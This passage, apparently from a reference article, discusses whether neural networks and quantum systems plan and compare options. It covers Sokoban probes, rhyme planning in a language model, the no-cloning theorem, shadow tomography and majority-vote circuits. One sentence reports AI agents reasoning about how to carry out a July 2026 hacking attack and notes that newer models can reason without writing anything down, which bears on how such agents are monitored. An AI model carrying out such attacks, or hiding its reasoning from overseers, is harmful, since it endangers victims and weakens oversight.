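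The evidence that the network compares plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it starts to plan an obvious route, drops it when it turns out to be blocked, and finds a longer one. In another example, it changes its plan for which box to push to which target. The network may be evaluating plans in these cases, but it could also be rejecting a plan that fails and taking the next one, without ever comparing two workable plans. The probes also give only one result per square, so they are poorly suited to detecting two competing plans that use the same square in different ways.

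Researchers would have more direct evidence if they could find a separate score for each route in the network and change it. If they lowered the short route's score without changing how the network represents either route, a network that compares routes should switch to the long one. In the actual experiment, they wrote the preferred plan into the network, so the experiment's success doesn't show how the network normally comes to prefer that plan.

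The network also complicates the claim that a policy which has finished training generally isn't an agent. Bush and colleagues show that, even after training, it revises its plans when walls appear or disappear during a level. It can adapt to some changes in what its actions do because it sees the board at every step. It presumably couldn't adapt if "up" started moving the player down, unless it had learned to notice this kind of change too.

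### Plans in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found internal activity for both "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had begun the second line. Language models produce text one piece at a time, so it could have written most of that line before selecting a rhyme. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", and the earlier words changed to fit the new ending.

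So the model, at least sometimes, chooses an ending in advance and writes towards it. It also has two candidates active at once, which the Sokoban probes couldn't easily have revealed. But the experiment doesn't show that the model works out the line each candidate would lead to and picks the better one, since it may choose "rabbit" just because the first line mentions a carrot.

Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and may list several options with the advantages of each. This is the most obvious sign of comparison in any of these systems. Levine reports that investigators of a hacking incident in July 2026 relied on transcripts of this kind, in which AI agents reasoned about how to carry out the attack. But he notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. A model could therefore make its choice internally and write a comparison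 that plays no part in it.

A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its choice by editing that reasoning. Suppose a model compares two train routes in writing, concludes that the first is quicker, and recommends it. The tester swaps the two journey times in the reasoning, removes the conclusion, and lets the model continue. If it now recommends the second route, the written comparison affects its choice. If it still recommends the first, its choice may have been settled before it wrote the comparison, or it may have rejected the edited times because they conflict with another source. The tester can tell these apart by using invented routes, for which the model has no other source of journey times.

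## Copying a world-model in a quantum system

Rats, people and trained networks can all use the same information about their surroundings more than once. Adlam and colleagues argue that a small, isolated quantum system generally can't, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. Such a system would have difficulty meeting either the modelling condition or the comparison condition.

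### Qubits, bases and decoherence

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has two corresponding states, $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, but it can also be in a *superposition* of them:

$$|\psi\rangle = a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle.$$

A *measurement* of the qubit in the 0/1 basis gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$. It leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so measuring again reveals nothing more about $a$ and $b$.

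The states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ form a *basis*. They are orthogonal, which means a measurement can tell them apart with certainty, and every other state of the qubit is a combination of them. The states $|+\rangle = (|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|-\rangle = (|0\rangle - |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ form another basis. If a qubit is in the state $|+\rangle$, measuring it in the first basis gives a random result, but measuring it in the second always gives $+$. Whether a state is a superposition depends on the basis, since $|0\rangle$ is an equal superposition of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$.

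An isolated quantum system undergoes *unitary evolution*, which is reversible and linear. Linearity means that a process acts on each part of a superposition as it would act on that part alone. If it turns $|0\rangle$ into $|A\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|B\rangle$, it turns $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$ into $a|A\rangle + b|B\rangle$.

Two qubits are *entangled* when neither has a definite state of its own. In the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, for example, any measurement of one qubit alone gives a random result, but measuring whether each qubit is 0 or 1 always gives the same result for both. *Fidelity* is the probability that a state passes a test for being the intended state. The fidelity of $|+\rangle$ with $|0\rangle$ is 1/2, which is also the average fidelity of a randomly chosen qubit state with $|0\rangle$.

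*Decoherence* happens when a system's surroundings become entangled with it. Suppose that stray air molecules end up in the state $|E_0\rangle$ if a qubit is 0 and $|E_1\rangle$ if it is 1. The qubit and the molecules together are then in the state

$$a|0\rangle|E_0\rangle + b|1\rangle|E_1\rangle.$$

If $|E_0\rangle$ and $|E_1\rangle$ are orthogonal, no measurement of the qubit alone can distinguish it from a qubit that is 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 otherwise. The surroundings have made $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ the preferred basis.

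Adlam and colleagues define a purely quantum system as one that evolves unitarily and coherently, without decoherence or collapse. The laws governing such a system may still single out one basis, but they don't drive the system into the states of that basis. For example, an isolated spin that starts perpendicular to a magnetic field keeps circling around it and never settles into pointing along or against the field. An agent that encounters such systems can't assume that they will be in the states of any particular basis.

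### The no-cloning theorem

Suppose that a machine copies $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ perfectly onto a blank qubit in the state $|R\rangle$:

$$|0\rangle|R\rangle \to |0\rangle|0\rangle, \qquad |1\rangle|R\rangle \to |1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

Linearity then determines what it does to a superposition:

$$(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)|R\rangle \to a|0\rangle|0\rangle + b|1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

But two separate copies of the superposition would be

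$$(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle) = a^2|00\rangle + ab|01\rangle + ab|10\rangle + b^2|11\rangle.$$

The two results match only if $a$ or $b$ is zero, so a machine that copies both basis states can't copy any superposition of them. If its input is $|+\rangle$, it produces the entangled pair described above, and each qubit in the pair has a fidelity of only 1/2 with $|+\rangle$.

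Adding more parts to the machine doesn't help. *Quantum cloning*, a review by Scarani, Iblisdir and colleagues, includes an auxiliary system in the proof, and the same contradiction follows. Physicists worked out the theorem in 1982, after Nick Herbert proposed a way to send signals faster than light that relied on a perfect copier.

The theorem allows copying in some cases. One machine can copy $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, and a different machine can copy $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$. Perfect copying that never fails is possible exactly when the state belongs to a known basis.

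### Taking a state out of the environment

Adlam and colleagues' agent must copy information from its environment into a world-model, and then copy that model for each action it considers. If the environment contains unknown quantum states, the no-cloning theorem rules out both kinds of copying.

The agent could avoid the first stage by swapping an unknown state in the environment with the contents of its memory. This transfers the state perfectly, but the agent's model then describes a state that is no longer in the environment, so it doesn't help the agent predict what will be found there.

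Swapping is useful only if other systems in the environment are in the same or a similar state. If there are enough of them, the agent can also take a fresh one for each action, so it doesn't need to copy anything at either stage. Adlam and colleagues call this environment highly unrealistic but allow it for the sake of argument, because they think the agent would still fail the selection condition.

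If the agent instead leaves the state where it is and becomes entangled with it, the result is the same as with the failed copying machine. The agent's memory becomes correlated with the answer to "0 or 1?", but the interaction spoils the answer to "+ or −?".

### Trying two actions on one copy

At the second stage, the agent has one copy of a state and two actions to test. Since an equal superposition of the two loses track of which action led to which outcome, Adlam and colleagues consider whether unequal weights could serve as labels. Suppose that one action would produce $|0\rangle$ and the other $|1\rangle$, and the agent gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3:

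$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,|1\rangle.$$

In the basis of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, the same state has weights of about 0.97 and 0.03. To find the labels, the agent would have to know which basis to use, and it doesn't if the outcomes are unknown. Even if it knew the basis, it couldn't read the weights from a single copy, because a measurement gives only one result. A more basic obstacle is that a weighted sum of two unitary operations usually isn't unitary, so the agent often can't perform it at all.

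### Recording a verdict and undoing the run

Because unitary evolution is reversible, a quantum agent could also work like a chess program that takes back each move it tries. It would apply an action to its one copy, record whether the result is the target $|0\rangle$, undo the action, and try the next one.

This works perfectly if the action produces exactly $|0\rangle$ or exactly $|1\rangle$. If it produces $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$, recording the verdict in another qubit gives

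$$a|0\rangle|\text{yes}\rangle + b|1\rangle|\text{no}\rangle.$$

Undoing the action changes the first qubit but leaves it entangled with the record. Its fidelity with the original state is then $|a|^4 + |b|^4$, which is about 0.98 for an action with a 99% chance of reaching the target, 0.625 for a 75% chance, and 0.5 for a 50% chance. The agent can restore the original state completely by also undoing the recording, but this erases the verdict.

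A short argument in *Relative States and the Environment* (2007) shows that no cleverer way of recording can avoid this. Suppose that the state is either $|v\rangle$ or $|w\rangle$, and that the agent makes a record, $|r_v\rangle$ or $|r_w\rangle$, without disturbing it. Unitary evolution preserves the overlap between any two states, written $\langle v|w\rangle$, which is 0 for orthogonal states and 1 for identical ones. The overlap before and after recording must therefore be the same:

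$$\langle v|w\rangle = \langle v|w\rangle\,\langle r_v|r_w\rangle.$$

Either $\langle v|w\rangle$ is 0, so the two states are orthogonal, or $\langle r_v|r_w\rangle$ is 1, so the two records are identical and the agent has learned nothing about which state it has.

But a test with a nearly certain result does very little damage to the state. *Shadow Tomography of Quantum States* (Aaronson, 2017) uses the gentle measurement lemma. If a state passes a test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the agent can afterwards recover a state within a distance of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the original, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means perfectly distinguishable. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the distance is at most 0.02. If the original state would pass each of ten different tests with at least 99.99% probability, the agent can run them one after another on the same copy, and all ten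 will pass with a probability of at least 80%.

One copy can also give some evidence about a whole list of actions. Aaronson describes a test by Harrow, Lin and Montanaro for deciding whether at least one action on a list is nearly certain to succeed or all of them are nearly certain to fail. Suppose there are ten actions, and either one is certain to succeed or their average chance of success is at most 0.1%. The test gives a positive result with a probability of at least 1/7 (about 14%) in the first case and at most 4% in the second. However, it doesn't identify the successful action.

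With many copies, the agent can make uncertain verdicts more certain. It can try an action on 100 copies, record only whether more than half reach the target, and undo all 100 runs. If the action has a 75% chance of success, the chance of a "no" is less than one in a million, so recording the verdict hardly disturbs the copies. But if the chance of success is very close to one half, recording the verdict can badly damage the whole batch. Aaronson describes such a state as being on a "knife-edge". An agent that doesn't know the state can't rule this out in advance.

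The third escape is therefore better than Adlam and colleagues suggest in their brief treatment of it. They say that undoing a calculation erases its outcome, but an agent can keep the outcome when it is close to certain. The agent can't reliably keep the outcome if it has only one copy of an arbitrary state, and deliberation is most useful when the agent doesn't know how an action will turn out.

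### Imperfect copies

The no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies, but approximate ones are possible. Scarani and colleagues begin with two simple methods for making two copies of a qubit. One is to measure the qubit in a randomly chosen basis and prepare two qubits in the state that the result indicates, which gives an average fidelity of 2/3. The other is to keep the original, add a qubit in a random state, and forget which is which. This gives an average fidelity of 3/4, because the original has a fidelity of 1 and the random qubit averages 1/2.

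The best possible machine that works equally well for every state gives two copies with a fidelity of 5/6 each. Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery found it in 1996. With one original and $M$ copies, the best fidelity is

$$\frac{2M+1}{3M}.$$

This fidelity falls towards 2/3 as $M$ increases. That limit equals the fidelity of the best estimate from a single measurement of the original. So a million clones contain no more information about the original than one good measurement of it.

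Adlam and colleagues conclude that approximate cloning can't adequately support the comparison condition, because the clones get worse as the number of actions increases. They point out that 5/6 is not much better than the 3/4 from adding a random qubit, and that 2/3 is not much better than the 1/2 from guessing. But clones distort the comparison less than these figures suggest. A clone behaves like a mixture of the true state and pure noise, so every action's chance of reaching the target moves towards one half by the same proportion. If one action has a 90% chance with the true state and another has 60%, the chances with two clones become about 77% and 57%.

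| Number of clones | Fidelity of each clone | Remaining difference between the two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.833 | 20 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.778 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.733 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 12 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 10 |

The better action always keeps the better chance, even with unlimited clones. But each clone gives only one "yes" or "no", and the agent can't average away the noise by making more clones, because they all come from the same original. An agent that compared 90% with 60% from one noisy trial of each would often be wrong.

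Uneven clones can reverse the agent's ranking of its actions. A cloning machine can make one clone with a fidelity of 0.95 if the other's fidelity falls to about 0.68. The agent might then test its best action on the worse clone and wrongly reject that action.

Cloning is less accurate for a detailed world-model than for a single qubit. For a system with $d$ orthogonal basis states, the best fidelity for two copies is $(d+3)/(2d+2)$. Ten qubits have $d = 1{,}024$, which gives about 0.501, only slightly above the 0.5005 from the simple method of adding a random state. As the number of clones grows, the fidelity falls towards $2/(d+1)$, or about 0.002 for ten qubits. These figures assume that the state could be anything, but an agent usually knows something about its environment.

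Prior knowledge of a state can make copies of it much more accurate. If the agent knows that a qubit is in one of two particular states, a machine designed for that pair can make two copies with a fidelity of at least 0.987, whichever two states they are. If it knows only that the qubit is in some equal superposition of $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, the fidelity is about 0.854. Other machines sometimes make perfect copies, but lose the original when they fail. They work only for a set of states in which none is a superposition of the others, so for a single qubit the set can contain at most two. They also need a measurement to show whether the copying succeeded, which a purely quantum agent can't make. Without the measurement, successes and failures are mixed together, so the copying is again imperfect.

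*Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned* (2025) describes a unitary process that stays within these limits while making any number of encrypted copies of an unknown qubit. It starts with pairs of entangled qubits. The original interacts with one qubit from each pair, which becomes an encrypted copy, and the remaining qubits together form the key. The key can decrypt any one of the copies perfectly, but decryption uses up the key. *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will* (2026) reports tests of the method on IBM processors with up to 154 qubits. The method could protect an agent's world-model against loss, since the key can decrypt any surviving copy, but it doesn't give the agent two usable copies on which to try two actions.

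### How decoherence makes copying possible

An agent can perfectly copy a state if it knows which basis the state belongs to. For $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, it only needs an operation that flips a blank qubit from 0 to 1 when the original is 1. The agent can repeat this as often as needed, so one state from the environment is enough to build a world-model and test any number of actions.

The basis only has to be approximately right. If a state is 99% $|0\rangle$ and 1% $|1\rangle$, the same operation produces two qubits with a fidelity of about 0.98. So a system needs an environment whose states are usually close to those of a known basis.

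Decoherence produces environments like this. *Quantum origin of quantum jumps* (Zurek, 2018) shows that when information about a system passes to something else, only the states in an orthogonal set can survive undisturbed, even if the transfer is imperfect. This is the overlap argument with the surroundings, rather than the agent, recording the information. Light and air molecules bounce off a bus differently depending on where it is, so they constantly record its position. A reasonably definite position survives this process, unlike a superposition of two places a metre apart.

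The states that survive also leave many copies of information about themselves in the surroundings, which Zurek calls quantum Darwinism. This makes the first stage of copying possible. A traveller at a bus stop catches a tiny fraction of the light from the bus, and other people can use the rest. They can all learn where the bus is without taking its state away from it, and then store and copy this information freely.

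Living things already depend on information that comes in a fixed set of distinguishable forms. Scarani and colleagues give the example of DNA, where the information depends on which molecules are present, not on superpositions of different molecules. The no-cloning theorem therefore doesn't prevent cells from copying it.

None of this requires unitary evolution to break down. In the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe always evolves unitarily, so measurements never cause a collapse. Decoherence divides the universe into branches that hardly affect one another, and within each branch large objects have fairly definite positions. *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) suggests that an observer can perceive only one branch at a time because perception depends on copying, so the world looks as if it had collapsed.

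Adlam and colleagues accept that agents can exist in an Everettian universe. In their terms, a human being in such a universe isn't a purely quantum system, because decoherence supplies a preferred basis. Their argument is therefore about small coherent systems whose states could be in any basis, and it doesn't show that unitary evolution itself rules out agency.

### Do more actions need more copies?

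An agent that can make measurements and store the results does not need a new copy of its world-model for each action. It can choose among a million actions with far fewer than a million copies of the unknown state.

The simplest example is a single qubit. Three numbers fully describe its state, and the agent can estimate them by measuring 100 copies in each of three bases. From these 300 results, it can calculate the chance that any action it understands will reach the target, with a typical error of 0.05 or less. The number of copies it needs does not depend on how many actions it compares.

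Describing a larger system completely takes many more numbers, about a million for ten qubits. Aaronson therefore asked how many copies an agent would need to learn only the answers to a list of $M$ yes-or-no tests, a task known as *shadow tomography*. Each test could be "perform this action, then check for the target", in which case the answers are the scores of $M$ actions. Using separate copies for each test requires a number roughly proportional to $M$. Aaronson proved that it is enough to use a number proportional to a power of $\log M$ times a factor that grows with the number of qubits.

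Aaronson's procedure starts with a guess that assumes nothing about the state. It then searches the list of actions for one whose score the guess gets badly wrong, using gentle collective tests and repeatedly halving the list. It corrects the guess to fit that action's score and searches again. The guess needs at most about as many corrections as there are qubits, because each correction removes a large share of what doesn't fit the true state.

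Two groups removed the dependence on the size of the system in 2026. Grewal, Pelecanos and colleagues, in *Pretty good shadow tomography* (2026), and Jeronimo, Huang and Liu, in *Dimension-Free Polylogarithmic Quantum Shadow Tomography* (2026), independently proved that the number of copies needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log(M)\,\log(M/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any score and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. With ordinary random samples instead of quantum states, the corresponding number is $\log(M/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, because an agent can reuse the same samples for every test. Quantum mechanics therefore adds at most a further factor of $\log M$.

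With five actions per step, there are about 9.8 million ten-step plans and 95 trillion twenty-step plans. An agent that used separate copies for each plan would need nearly ten million times as many copies for the twenty-step plans as for the ten-step ones. Under the new bound, it needs about four times as many.

These methods reduce the number of copies the agent needs but not the amount of computation, and the agent still has to consider every plan. The best methods also require it to store many copies in a quantum memory and measure them together. Grewal and colleagues' proof, which AI models generated, shows that a suitable measurement exists but doesn't give a practical way to perform it.

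An agent needs even fewer copies if its scores only have to be accurate on average. Grewal and colleagues show that $n$ copies are enough to keep the average squared error below $2/n$, however many actions there are. But scores with a low average error can be useless for choosing an action. Suppose that exactly one action in a thousand works. An agent that gives every action a score of zero fails to identify the one that works, yet its average squared error is only 0.001.

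*Classical shadows* are a simpler method that doesn't need a quantum memory. In *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements*, Huang, Kueng and Preskill (2020) apply a randomly chosen unitary operation to each copy, measure every qubit, and store the operation and the results in an ordinary memory. They can estimate many properties of the original state from these records without choosing the properties beforehand, so an agent could use old records to score an action it thought of later.

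The number of copies again grows with $\log M$, but it also depends on the kind of property. For some properties that involve all the qubits at once, it can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Chen, Cotler and colleagues, in *Exponential separations between learning with and without quantum memory* (2021), prove that without a quantum memory, the hardest lists of $M$ tests on $n$ qubits need a number of copies roughly proportional to $M$ or $2^n$, whichever is smaller. In these cases, the number of copies grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions until it reaches the limit set by the size of the system.

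Adlam and colleagues score an action by how close it brings the unknown state to one fixed target state, which avoids this worst case. This score is the same as how close the unknown state is to the state that the action would turn into the target. Huang and colleagues show that classical shadows can estimate many such scores with a number of copies that doesn't depend on the system's size. The calculations may still be slow, but the number of copies needn't grow in proportion to the number of actions.

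These methods all estimate probabilities from repeated trials, so they don't help an agent that has only one copy of an unknown state. In an environment with many copies, an agent using these methods doesn't need a separate quantum copy of its world-model for each action, but it still needs something it can use repeatedly. With classical shadows, this is the stored list of measurement results, which the agent can read as often as it likes because the results are in a known basis. This supports Adlam and colleagues' broader claim that agency needs classical resources, but undermines the idea that an agent needs one copy per action.

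A purely quantum system could go through the same interactions without the final measurements. Its estimates would then usually be in a superposition, entangled with the copies used to obtain them. The system would have to turn that superposition into a single action.

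## Choosing an action in a quantum system

In an environment with unlimited qubits in the same unknown state $|\psi\rangle$, a purely quantum system does not need to copy anything, so only the selection condition can stop it from being an agent. Adlam and colleagues argue that the system fails this condition.

In the paper's set-up, the agent wants to turn a qubit in the environment into $|0\rangle$. It can choose from a short list of unitary operations, none of which works for every state. The set-up excludes systems that can reset a qubit to $|0\rangle$ from any initial state, because such a system would have nothing to deliberate about.

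### Why linearity rules out exact selection

The agent tries action $U_1$ on one copy and action $U_2$ on another, with these results:

$$U_1|\psi\rangle = a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle, \qquad U_2|\psi\rangle = c|0\rangle + d|1\rangle.$$

The first action is better if $|a|$ is larger than $|c|$. The agent can't measure the two test qubits, but it can let them control what happens to a third copy. If the first test qubit is 0 and the second is 1, the first action worked and the second failed, so the agent should apply $U_1$. In the opposite case it should apply $U_2$:

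$$|01\rangle|\psi\rangle \to |01\rangle\,U_1|\psi\rangle, \qquad |10\rangle|\psi\rangle \to |10\rangle\,U_2|\psi\rangle.$$

If both actions worked or both failed, it doesn't matter for now what the operation does, so we write its result as $|?\rangle$ for 00 and $|?'\rangle$ for 11.

These rules already fix what happens when the tests end in superpositions. By linearity, the three qubits end up in the state

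$$ac\,|?\rangle + ad\,|01\rangle\,U_1|\psi\rangle + bc\,|10\rangle\,U_2|\psi\rangle + bd\,|?'\rangle.$$

If $U_1$ is the better action, the third qubit should end up in the state $U_1|\psi\rangle$, so the whole expression should have the form $|z\rangle\,U_1|\psi\rangle$, where $|z\rangle$ is any state of the test qubits. The term with $bc$ prevents this because it applies the worse action. It vanishes only if the first action is certain to succeed or the second is certain to fail.

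Adlam and colleagues check whether some choice of $|?\rangle$ or $|?'\rangle$ could fix this. The choices they try work only when one of the actions is certain to succeed or certain to fail. But they don't try every choice, and a circuit could also run more than two tests.

A more general argument comes from the theory of programmable circuits. Nielsen and Chuang, in *Programmable quantum gate arrays*, prove that a fixed unitary circuit can apply either of two different operations on command, without error, only if the states that give the commands are orthogonal. Their theorem is about circuits that work on any target. Here the target is another copy of the state under test, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but its method does. (The adaptation that follows is this reference's own.)

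Let the two actions be doing nothing and flipping the qubit, which swaps $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. Consider two possible states of the environment:

$$|\psi\rangle = \sqrt{0.51}\,|0\rangle + i\sqrt{0.49}\,|1\rangle, \qquad |\phi\rangle = \sqrt{0.49}\,|0\rangle + i\sqrt{0.51}\,|1\rangle.$$

Doing nothing is slightly better for $|\psi\rangle$, and flipping is slightly better for $|\phi\rangle$. Suppose some circuit uses $n$ copies in total and always leaves the last one in the state the better action would produce. Unitary evolution preserves overlaps. At the start, the overlap between $n$ copies of $|\psi\rangle$ and $n$ copies of $|\phi\rangle$ is $0.9998^n$. At the end, it is at most the overlap between $|\psi\rangle$ and the flipped version of $|\phi\rangle$, which is 0.02. With 100 copies, the initial overlap is about 0.98, so no such circuit exists.

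The two numbers become compatible only at about 19,600 copies. If the probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9%, that takes about 3.1 million copies. However many copies the circuit uses, some pair of states is too close together for it to work. Adlam and colleagues are therefore right that no unitary operation always applies the better of these two actions, and extra copies don't change that.

### Doing nothing or flipping the qubit

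Adlam and colleagues work through a circuit for the same two actions. It tests them by leaving one copy alone and flipping another, then uses both copies to control what it does to a third. If only one action worked, the circuit applies that action. If both or neither worked, it applies an equal superposition of the two, because Adlam and colleagues think an arbitrary choice would be undesirable. These two actions can be superposed in this way, although most pairs of operations can't.

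If the environment's state is $|1\rangle$, the untouched copy stays at 1 and the flipped copy becomes 0. The circuit then flips the third copy, which ends in the state $|0\rangle$ with a fidelity of 1. The circuit does equally well if the environment's state is $|0\rangle$. Adlam and colleagues call this the classical limit. An agent that knows its environment contains only these two states can choose the best action every time, and the third qubit doesn't become entangled with the tests.

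Now suppose that the state is $\sqrt{3/4}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{1/4}\,|1\rangle$, which has a probability of 3/4 of being 0. The tests then end in a superposition of all four possible results:

| Untouched copy | Flipped copy | Weight | Action on the third copy | Chance that it is then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9/16 | Nothing | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | Flip | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/16 | Superposition of both | 1/2 |
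| 1 | 1 | 3/16 | Superposition of both | 1/2 |

Multiplying each weight by the chance beside it and adding the results gives a fidelity of 0.625. A system that always did nothing would get 0.75 for this state, so deliberation lowers the fidelity here.

The low fidelity isn't due to the rule for ties. If the circuit did nothing whenever the tests agreed, its fidelity would rise to 0.719 for this state but fall to 0.531 for the mirror-image state, which has a 1/4 probability of being 0. The average of the two would still be 0.625.

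The loss comes from trying each action only once, which gives weak evidence about a random outcome, whether the coins are quantum or not. Adlam and colleagues attribute it to the entanglement between the tests and the target, which they say "corrupts" the target, but the same loss occurs with ordinary coins. For example, an agent wants heads from a bag of identical bent coins that land heads three times in four, and it can either leave the result of a toss alone or turn the coin over afterwards without looking. If the agent doesn't know which way the coins are bent, tests each action on one toss, and picks at random when both tests give the same result, it gets heads 62.5% of the time.

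### Four circuits on 26 states

Adlam and colleagues tested this circuit and three others on 26 input states. The states of a qubit correspond to the points on a sphere, with $|0\rangle$ at the north pole and $|1\rangle$ at the south pole. The 26 states lie in the directions of a cube's 6 faces, 12 edges and 8 corners seen from its centre, so they cover the sphere fairly evenly.

| Actions tested | Copies used | Worst fidelity | Average | Best |
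|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Nothing, flip | 3 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Nothing, Hadamard, flip | 4 | 0.436 | 0.694 | 0.927 |
| Nothing, three half-turns | 5 | 0.448 | 0.659 | 0.770 |

The Hadamard operation swaps $|0\rangle$ with $|+\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ with $|-\rangle$. The half-turns rotate the sphere about three perpendicular axes, all equally far from $|0\rangle$. For comparison, a random qubit from the environment has an average fidelity of 1/2.

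A longer list of actions should help, because it is more likely to include one that suits the state. By this reference's own calculation, a system that always applied the best action on its list would average 0.75 over all possible inputs with two actions, 0.80 with the Hadamard added, and 0.87 with the list in the last row. The circuits fall further below these averages as the list grows, and the circuit with four actions does slightly worse than the one with two.

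The circuit in the first row tests only the flip. It flips the next copy if the test worked and leaves it alone otherwise. Adlam and colleagues call it a "proto-agent" because it doesn't deliberate about two options, and they note that it does just as well as the circuit that compares two. This is because both tests give evidence about the same choice, whether to flip. An untouched copy that is 0 and a flipped copy that is 1 both favour doing nothing. With two tests and ties split evenly, the second test doesn't change how often the circuit chooses correctly. If the input has a probability $p$ of being 0, both circuits have a fidelity of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

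Adlam and colleagues also gave the circuits approximate clones made from a single copy. The average scores hardly changed, at 0.667, 0.667, 0.694 and 0.658, because the circuits use correlations between the clones. With the clones, the two simplest circuits scored exactly 2/3 on every input instead of varying between 1/2 and 1. Because the clones are entangled, they don't count this as deliberation.

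They also deny that circuits with real copies choose a single best action. One reason is that the fidelities are low. They accept that 2/3 might be adequate for some decision processes but don't think it amounts to agency. The other reason is that the circuit generally applies a mixture of actions and leaves the target entangled with the tests. If one action has a 90% chance of success and the other is certain to fail, the first is clearly better, but the circuit still puts 10% of its weight on a superposition of the two. They argue that even if the result is close to $|0\rangle$, the agent hasn't chosen the best option.

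A better circuit could answer the complaint about fidelity, and they leave open whether one exists.

### Letting a majority of copies decide

It does exist, and it is simple. The calculation here is this reference's own and doesn't come from Adlam and colleagues.

A circuit takes an odd number $K$ of test copies and flips the next copy if most of them are 1; otherwise it leaves the next copy alone. This operation only rearranges the 0/1 basis states, so it is unitary and involves no measurement. The circuit can also flip some of the test copies and leave others alone, as long as a copy that is 1 after being flipped counts as a vote for doing nothing. This lets it compare both actions on separate copies, as the comparison condition requires.

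If each copy has a probability $p$ of being 0, the weight on "most are 0" is

$$V_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{K-j}.$$

The circuit does nothing with weight $V_K$ and flips with weight $1 - V_K$, so its fidelity is

$$F_K = V_K\,p + (1 - V_K)(1-p).$$

For $p = 3/4$ and $K = 3$, $V_3$ is $27/64 + 27/64 = 0.844$. The fidelity is then $0.844 \times 0.75 + 0.156 \times 0.25 = 0.672$.

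To average over all inputs, note that if every point on the sphere is equally likely, so is every value of $p$ from 0 to 1. It follows that every number of 0s among the test copies, from none to $K$, is equally likely. If $j$ of the $K$ copies are 0, the next copy is 0 with probability $(j+1)/(K+2)$. When 0s are in the majority, the circuit leaves the next copy alone and succeeds with that probability. When 1s are in the majority, it flips the next copy and does equally well by symmetry. The average fidelity is therefore the average of $(j+1)/(K+2)$ for $j$ from $(K+1)/2$ to $K$:

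$$\bar{F}_K = \frac{3K+5}{4(K+2)} = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(K+2)}.$$

| Test copies $K$ | Fidelity for $p = 3/4$ | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.714 |
| 11 | 0.733 | 0.731 |
| 101 | 0.750 | 0.748 |

The first row matches the two simplest circuits of Adlam and colleagues. As $K$ grows, the fidelity for the 3/4 input approaches 0.75, the same as doing nothing. The average over all inputs also approaches 3/4. This is the highest average these two actions can achieve, because it is the average of the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

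The circuit with three test copies averages 0.703 on the 26 test states, higher than any of the four original circuits, and it uses no more copies than the one that tests three actions. The method also extends to longer lists of actions, with the circuit trying each action on many copies and applying the one with the most successes.

The linearity argument shows that no operation can apply the better action exactly for every input. The selection condition is weaker, since it requires an agent to act on the best option reliably but not always. If one action is better by some fixed margin, a purely quantum system with enough copies can approximate the better action arbitrarily closely.

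Programmable circuits have the same pattern. *Scalable programmable quantum gates and a new aspect of the additivity problem* shows that no finite control register can encode every operation exactly, but that a large enough register can approximate every operation as closely as desired. Nielsen and Chuang avoided the limit set by their own theorem in a different way, with a circuit that can apply any single-qubit operation exactly but succeeds only one time in four. A purely quantum system can't use this method, because it takes a measurement to tell whether the circuit has succeeded.

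### Near ties

The majority circuit needs many copies when the actions are almost equally good. If $p$ is 0.51, then with eleven test copies, only about 53% of the weight is on the better action. Raising this to 99% takes about 13,500 copies.

These mistakes do little harm, because flipping a qubit with $p = 0.51$ lowers the chance of success by only 0.02. The circuit's fidelity falls furthest below that of the better action at intermediate margins, where mistakes are still fairly common and each does more harm. For large $K$, the gap is never more than about $0.17/\sqrt{K}$, which is about 0.017 with 101 test copies and 0.0017 with 10,001. So if reliability matters in proportion to how much the choice matters, near ties are not a serious objection to the circuit.

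Classical agents have the same difficulty. Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, define an agent's decision margin as the difference in value between its best action and the next best. They note that as this margin shrinks, an agent that estimates values from noisy simulations may need arbitrarily many simulations to identify the best action.

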